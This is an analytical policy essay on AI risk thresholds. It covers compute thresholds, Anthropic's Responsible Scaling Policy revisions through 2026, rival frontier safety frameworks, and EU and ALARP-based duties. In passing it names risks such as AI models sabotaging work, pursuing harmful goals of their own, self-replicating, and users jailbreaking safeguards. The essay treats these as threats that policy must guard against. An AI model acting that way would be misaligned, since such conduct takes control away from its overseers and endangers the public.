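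Running a model many times on a problem takes very little computation compared with training it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token. If it makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it uses 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one five-millionth of a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Yet repeated attempts can greatly increase the danger, because a hacker may need only one success.

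*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the compute thresholds it examined in Europe, Britain and the United States attached any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and Goemans and colleagues note that inference can replace training only within limits.

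Developers and users can also build a system around a model, with tools, memory and other models to check its work. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability of the kind that attackers prize. The tools added ability without adding training compute. A company could similarly combine ten specialised models, each trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Their total training compute would be nine times the European threshold, but each model would fall below it because the law counts them separately.

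Some users have resources that the developer can't test with. For example, a government could give a model classified data on pathogens or software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Few people have such data, so this matters more for what governments might do than for the general public.

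Capability gains made after training also weaken capability thresholds, because a developer can't test every tool or method that users may later combine with its model. But a capability test can at least include good tools and plenty of running time, which a count of training compute doesn't measure.

### A first filter, and the models it misses

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and, like the Frontier Model Forum, want compute only as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should not be the only threshold and may work best, if lawmakers use it at all, as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. Ansari also considers it a useful first filter but an insufficient system of regulation.

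This defence works better for harmless models that the filter catches than for dangerous ones that it misses. A closer look can clear a harmless model, and the European procedure allows a provider to show, with some paperwork, that its model is an exception. A dangerous model that the filter misses gets no closer look, so the mistake may be discovered only after the model has done harm.

The European rules are better than the American ones at catching models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the scientific panel can raise an alert, and most providers of models above 10²³ FLOP already have to keep documentation that the Commission can request. SB 53 gives California's officials no similar power to add individual models. A low threshold with light duties, such as notifying a regulator and running a short set of tests, would miss fewer models,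 but it would also bring in far more models to process, so the tests would need to be cheap.

### What experts thought of compute thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, from universities, governments, companies and civil society.

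| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
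| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Respondents disagreed more about whether to have compute thresholds than about any other statement. They were more supportive of using compute as a first filter, though industry respondents averaged −0.17 on that statement while everyone else averaged 0.79. Some of this gap may exist because companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, but companies may also know more about how easily a developer can get around a compute count.

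The experts also supported a duty like ALARP. They agreed, with an average of 0.90, that companies should add safeguards when risk falls between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

The survey doesn't settle whether thresholds are a good idea, because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask that directly, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. They also ran the survey just as reasoning models were making inference much more important, so opinion on training compute may have become less favourable since.

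### Regulating companies, systems and uses

If individual models are the wrong thing to regulate, lawmakers could regulate the companies that develop them. American bank regulators similarly apply stricter supervision to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. A company-wide rule would cover a developer's security, its internal use of unreleased models and all its smaller models together, so the developer couldn't avoid the rule by splitting one large model into ten.

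However, a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI is. Bommasani and colleagues point out that small organisations such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build very influential models, while a rule based on staff numbers would catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A rule based on spending on AI research would avoid the second problem, because it ignores a supermarket chain's other business, and part of the first, because it covers a start-up that has raised billions but sold little. Anthropic's proposal uses research spending for this or a similar reason, but it still requires a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so it would exempt a developer that spent billions on many efficient models below that figure.

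Goemans and colleagues recommend supplementing rules on models with other regulation. Their options include rules for the systems that companies build on top of models, the organisations that supply them, AI agents that act on people's behalf, and the cloud companies that run them. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and rules for systems would move some responsibility from model developers to their customers. But the customer is often the only one who knows which tools an agent has.

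Cloud companies could identify customers who buy unusual amounts of computation, much as banks verify their customers' identities. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models. Monitoring people's prompts also intrudes on their privacy far more than recording the size of a training run, and cloud companies can't monitor models that run on people's own computers.

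Rules based on use put the duty on the party closest to the harm. An employer that screens job applicants with AI can check the results for bias, whereas the model's developer may not know about the employer. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest counting users, because a flaw in a widely used model affects more people. The EU already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users a month in Europe.

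These rules suit harms from ordinary, lawful use. They are much weaker against catastrophic misuse, because someone planning an attack will not register that purpose, and a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Use also becomes clear only after release, when it may be too late to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. To guard against such misuse, a regulator needs to pick out models before release, and training compute is the easiest number to get by then.

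## Anthropic's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

A training compute threshold can cover a model before anyone knows what it can do, but most frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, partly because its models kept approaching the thresholds without clearly crossing them.

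### The if-then design of 2023

The original policy consisted of conditional commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to models at the time, while ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would require.

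This approach was graded, but a threshold could also become a limit. Anthropic called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund describe an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

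Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its own staff would work faster on safeguards if a launch depended on them. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments might later turn it into law. It wanted to use each threshold to show rivals and governments the evidence of danger and urge them to act. Anthropic expected to need governments' help with the highest levels, and hoped they would see the danger by then.

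The first version also allowed for models becoming more capable between tests. Anthropic planned to test its models at least every time effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, rose fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If the danger begins at 60 units, for example, the warning should come at 10. A model that passes its tests at 9 units will be tested again by 36, before it becomes dangerous.

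Within a year, Anthropic found that it couldn't predict abilities well enough to establish such a buffer. Anthropic (2026) also lists lapses from that first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer and the pre-specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

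The levels also became less meaningful. The 2024 revision demoted the threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, because Anthropic no longer thought that level of ability was dangerous enough to require ASL-3. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to write tests for the next level by the time its models reached the current one, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

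### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that a model was below the threshold for biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them doesn't prove that a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

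To assess the risk, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial. It also called these results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended, as had happened with the 2025 trial of novices. By February 2026, nine months after switching on the safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It called this uncertain position a "zone of ambiguity".

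The zone of uncertainty around a threshold can be wide. Suppose the threshold is 50 on some scale of ability, tests are accurate to within 15 points, and each new model gains 10 points. Evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold while its score is between 35 and 65, so the uncertainty lasts for about three generations of models. A cautious company would act at 35, while one that waits for proof would not act until 65. Better tests would narrow the zone, but in biology they are slow and expensive.

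ASL-3 brought real improvements. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Some other companies introduced similar filters for biology. The burden of meeting the standard was bearable, which made it easier to act before the evidence was clear.

In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a weapon-maker was more likely to jailbreak a public model than to steal one, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft.

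The filters also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. So for most of the first year of its official ASL-3 safeguards, the residual risk was higher than the company believed.

### When can a model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic had similar trouble with AI that speeds up AI research. From March 2025 its policy had two thresholds for this. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

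In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. But it added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold, because the company did much of the work that a crossing would have required without having to decide whether the model had crossed it.

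METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in the Risk Report that Anthropic published the same month. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On this evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

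### Karnofsky's case for a rewrite

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line of risk. For the original plan to work, the line had to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious danger on the public, but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. In practice, a company can spend a long time unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone during that time would look alarmist and its rivals would carry on.

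Karnofsky's other argument is about incentives. The higher thresholds called for security against the best-equipped governments, and the research organisation RAND describes its own top standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff therefore had a strong reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold, or that the safeguards were good enough. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

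Vague rules seem to lead cautious managers of nuclear plants to do too much. Anthropic, however, judged its own models, and declaring that one had crossed a threshold was the more burdensome choice, so any ambiguity favoured carrying on.

This argument is good, even though it comes from someone whose company escaped a burdensome promise by accepting it. But it also supports a different remedy, which is to keep the burdensome consequence and let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic replies that outside review of this kind has no well-established organisations or procedures. Few people have both the necessary expertise and no ties to the company, and a reviewer who got it wrong could do a lot of damage. These problems are reasons to build up outside reviewers, and they aren't evidence that self-assessment works.

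### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy kept capability thresholds but no longer promised that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The table follows the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

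| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's second-highest standard, SL4 |
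| AI has enough access and autonomy to commit disastrous sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Carry out security projects, log all critical development work and test the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that even states, employees and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

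The last column resembles a British safety case. But no regulator has to accept Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic has promised to follow these recommendations only under certain conditions.

Anthropic would delay development or release in two situations. In the first, it is about to have a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

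Both conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI's best model matches or beats Anthropic's on several measures, so Anthropic can hardly be sure it leads. It also knows little about its rivals' private precautions. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, but says it remains free to pause for other reasons.

The rewrite also changed which dangers have thresholds. Williams and Freund note that it removed nuclear and radiological weapons and earlier references to cyber operations without explanation. Two months later, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at hacking, a danger for which the policy had no threshold.

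### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. For each type of danger, the company estimates the residual risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This is closer to a continuous duty than the old policy was, because Anthropic must report on risk even when no model has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic only has to describe the risk, whereas ALARP requires employers to reduce it.

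Anthropic can also defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low. If it does so while judging the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

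In August 2026, the ratings for two of the four types of danger got worse, but neither went above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had become too capable for the best tests. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust could have asked for an outside review but had not (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). He also found it odd that hacking was not among the main types of danger.

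Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. The company calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress. One goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic wanted its own method to match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, by January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with nearly five months of bounty results.

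Karnofsky prefers goals like this because they are ambitious but achievable, and he thinks public embarrassment is enough incentive to meet them. The October result is some support for his view. But Anthropic writes the goals and judges the results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a goal was ambitious.

### The lost pause

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have cost the company a great deal. Governments can much more easily ignore a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies the release anyway. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming any more transparent.

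Williams and Freund became more positive after a closer look. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old exception would have let it carry on. If Anthropic had used the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing highly capable models.

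Mowshowitz was among those who saw the change as a broken promise. Anthropic could point to the exception in the old text, but many readers had understood the pause as binding, and the company had not corrected them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The loss of trust matters because a voluntary policy has little force unless people expect the company to keep it, and anyone who relied on the pause now has reason to wonder how long the new commitments will last.

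### A threshold at double speed

The threshold for AI research caused the most trouble after the rewrite. Anthropic has reworded it repeatedly.

| Version | When AI crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same basic test, but clarified to mean doubling AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
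| 3.4, July 2026 | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI, and seems likely to speed up further |

The April clarification makes a big difference. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they may have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it matters as much as labour, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase by a factor of four to nine (2² to 3²). Cotra's best guess was about ten, because new ideas also become harder to find.

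The July wording also excludes a case where the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate rapidly. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

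Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

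Nobody can measure progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's wider study estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

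Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration. On 9 November, Anthropic had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

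Using forecasts makes sense here because by the time tests show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. But Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot judge the forecast.

The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives, since Anthropic made it after removing its burdensome consequence. Under the new policy, Anthropic mainly had to continue its security and testing projects and get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. But there are other explanations for the declaration. The evidence had become stronger, and a company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out important facts.

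### The delay of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement against Anthropic. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

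In response to the charge of racing, Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. The critics can answer that the company's influence on its rivals' safety is hard to measure, while its own faster progress is well documented.

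In the same essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up.

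No threshold triggered the delay. Anthropic had declared its AI research threshold met 20 days earlier, but its policy did not make a pause automatic, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without having committed to it in advance. It is weaker evidence than a pause under the old policy would have been, because Anthropic chose the timing and length and could have chosen not to stop.

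The six-week delay probably has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its next model harder to steal or misuse.

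### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the missing number

OpenAI set two capability levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it committed to halting development until it had specified them.

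One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is to speed up progress fivefold for several months, so the doubling that Anthropic declared would fall well short. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, an exception much like Anthropic's old one. OpenAI met the same ambiguity as Anthropic in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

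Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs tests that should alert it before a model reaches one, similar to Anthropic's original buffer. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a level. A year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind warned that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether the rest of the industry adopted them.

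*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of these frameworks between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores cover written policies, not conduct, and predate Anthropic's rewrite.

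One of the most widespread gaps was that companies, unlike HSE, did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe risk in words, so when the company raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers couldn't tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

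## Duties to keep reducing AI risk: European law and proposals based on ALARP

Anthropic's policy requires the company to describe residual risk, but not to keep reducing it. European law imposes a continuous duty to reduce risk, but on a different group of products, which the AI Act calls high-risk systems. This is the tier just below the uses the Act bans. It includes systems that affect people's access to education, jobs and essential services, and some systems that police use.

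### As far as technically feasible

The European Commission's *Article 9*, as it stood in July 2026, sets both a ceiling on risk and a continuous duty to reduce it. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. If design can't remove a risk, they must add controls where appropriate and give users the information they need. So even a provider whose system already poses an acceptable risk has to keep looking for feasible improvements.

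Radiation rules similarly set a dose limit and a duty to reduce doses below it. But ALARA and ALARP both let a firm reject a precaution that costs too much, while Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention cost.

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks hospital patients by urgency, and the company could reduce missed emergencies in three ways. The ALARP column assumes that a firm must spend up to three times the benefit.

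| Improvement | Cost | Value of harm prevented | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP, factor of 3 | "Technically feasible", read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on better records | €200,000 | €500,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| Have a second model check each ranking | €1 million | €400,000 | May refuse | Required | Required |
| Run fifty models and compare them | €20 million | €200,000 | May refuse | May refuse | Required |

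A court might not read the words so literally. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or technical information, and it requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in applying them. The company could argue that running fifty models is neither reasonable nor appropriate. But the article sets no ratio of cost to benefit that the company could cite, and the U.S. Supreme Court has held that the word "feasible" in workplace law did not require a cost-benefit test.

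### Medical devices and the hidden cost analysis

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) warned against this wording in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* because European makers of medical devices had already had trouble with it.

In 2010 the Commission objected to the main risk standard for medical devices because it treated "as far as possible" as if it meant ALARP. The standards body clarified that in Europe firms had to reduce every risk without considering economics. The organisations that certify devices reported that this left them unsure when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep analysing costs, but in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art measures as proof that a firm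 had done everything possible, and "state of the art" seemed to mean roughly what good firms were already doing.

This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show whether devices became safer or more dangerous. But it suggests that firms still consider cost when a rule forbids it, and that they do so where regulators can't check their reasoning.

A duty to reduce risk regardless of anything else can also make a product useless. For example, a triage system that ranked every patient as urgent would never miss an emergency, but it wouldn't help staff decide whom to treat first. European medical device law requires firms to reduce risk "as far as possible", but defines the phrase so that they needn't make changes that worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The draft AI law used the same phrase without the definition.

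Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise. The final article adopted Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible". It left out Parliament's proposals that providers weigh measures against a system's benefits and that their judgment of acceptable risk be reasonable.

Technical standards will probably settle much of what remains unclear. StandICT.eu, a European standardisation project, describes a standard on AI risk management for Article 9 and says that defining acceptable residual risk is a key task. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should make this decision, because industry insiders dominate these bodies, which have little experience of human rights.

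### The Code of Practice: judging the same model repeatedly

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers companies with the most capable general-purpose models one way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

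For each of these risks, a company defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also writes acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

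The judgment must include a safety margin. Suppose a company defines a tier by a model's ability to take over a certain kind of network in 50% of attempts, and its own model succeeds in 20%. If the company thinks its tests understate the model's ability by 10 percentage points and users' tools could add another 15 after release, it should treat the model as if it scored 45%, and also allow for safeguards that might fail. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin because it couldn't predict abilities well enough. The Code asks only for an "appropriate" margin, which companies can maintain more easily than a fixed one, though regulators will find it harder to check.

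The chapter also has an extensive timetable for reassessment.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Throughout development and use | Runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as a set amount of compute or a wider release |
| Before release | Completes a full assessment and reports to the EU's AI Office |
| When new facts undermine its earlier judgment | Repeats the assessment, before release if the cause is a deliberate change to the model |
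| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Updates the report, with some exceptions |
| At least every 12 months after release | Reviews its whole safety framework |
| Within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident | Sends a first report, sooner for worse kinds of harm |

A company following this timetable should notice if a later version of a model is much better at hacking, as happened with Mythos Preview. It would also have to reconsider the risk if users gained new tools or ran the model for longer, neither of which changes its training compute.

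However, while assessment under the Code is continuous, the Code ties safeguards to reaching an acceptable level of risk and has no general requirement to reduce it further. A company that barely met its own criterion could turn down a $10,000 safeguard that would halve the remaining risk. Article 9 would probably require the same safeguard for a tool that screens job applicants, which is odd because a general-purpose model could do far more damage.

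The European Commission also lets companies express risk in words, such as "moderate", so the AI Office may have no number to challenge. Its staff will need enough expertise to challenge the companies' reasoning. The experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Two risk thresholds with a duty between them

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of GovAI, describe a way to combine risk thresholds with ALARP. Above an upper threshold, a company may not go ahead. Below a lower one, it needs no further safeguards. Between the two, the ALARP duty applies, as in Britain's three regions. They say this approach is common in other industries and that AI regulators could adopt it, but they don't specifically recommend it.

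Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, by working out which capability would make the risk too high. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Risk thresholds in other industries vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one set of British thresholds for transporting dangerous substances sets the unacceptable yearly chance at one in 10,000 and the acceptable chance at one in a million. Swiss thresholds for tunnels and fixed installations are 100,000 times stricter.

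Suppose a regulator adopts the British numbers for the risk an AI model adds, and suppose twenty people a year try to make a weapon that would kill 1,000 people. The table shows how the added risk depends on how much the model improves each person's chance of success.

| Chance of success added to each attempt | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Added yearly risk if safeguards block nine attempts in ten |
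|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Without safeguards, the ALARP duty begins when the model adds one in 20 million to each attempt's chance of success, and release becomes unacceptable at one in 200,000. Safeguards that block nine attempts in ten raise both thresholds tenfold. The regulator could therefore set a capability threshold at one in 200,000 and require these safeguards above it.

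The last step, deciding which test result corresponds to one in 200,000, is difficult. Researchers could not tell from the 2025 laboratory trial whether AI had helped novices at all, so no trial of that size could detect an effect this small, and experts would have to judge its size. The number of people who try to make such weapons is also uncertain, and intelligence agencies know more about it than AI companies do.

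For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its risk estimate contradicts, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible for a company setting its own policy but harder to build into a legal duty, because a developer that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard could always say it distrusted the estimate.

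### ALARP in AI safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that researchers have drafted for frontier AI. In most of these, the evidence that a finished model is safe to release is that tests have found no serious problem. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to justify its engineering decisions throughout development, not only show that its test planes didn't crash.

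Feakins and colleagues propose that AI developers identify hazards before training, remove those they can, reduce the others and record who accepts the residual risk. For biological weapons, a developer might start by removing dangerous material from its training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add more safeguards because that training is imperfect. They suggest ALARP as the test for when developers can stop reducing the risk. The duty would then begin before training, when a developer can still choose what goes into a model and many changes are cheaper.

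They also hope ALARP can solve a problem with severity. The harm from human extinction may look infinite, and multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, even if a model has only a tiny chance of causing it. They suggest that under ALARP, a developer could still release the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

If a harm is infinite, reducing its probability by any amount has infinite benefit, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to that benefit. ALARP would therefore require every effective precaution, however expensive.

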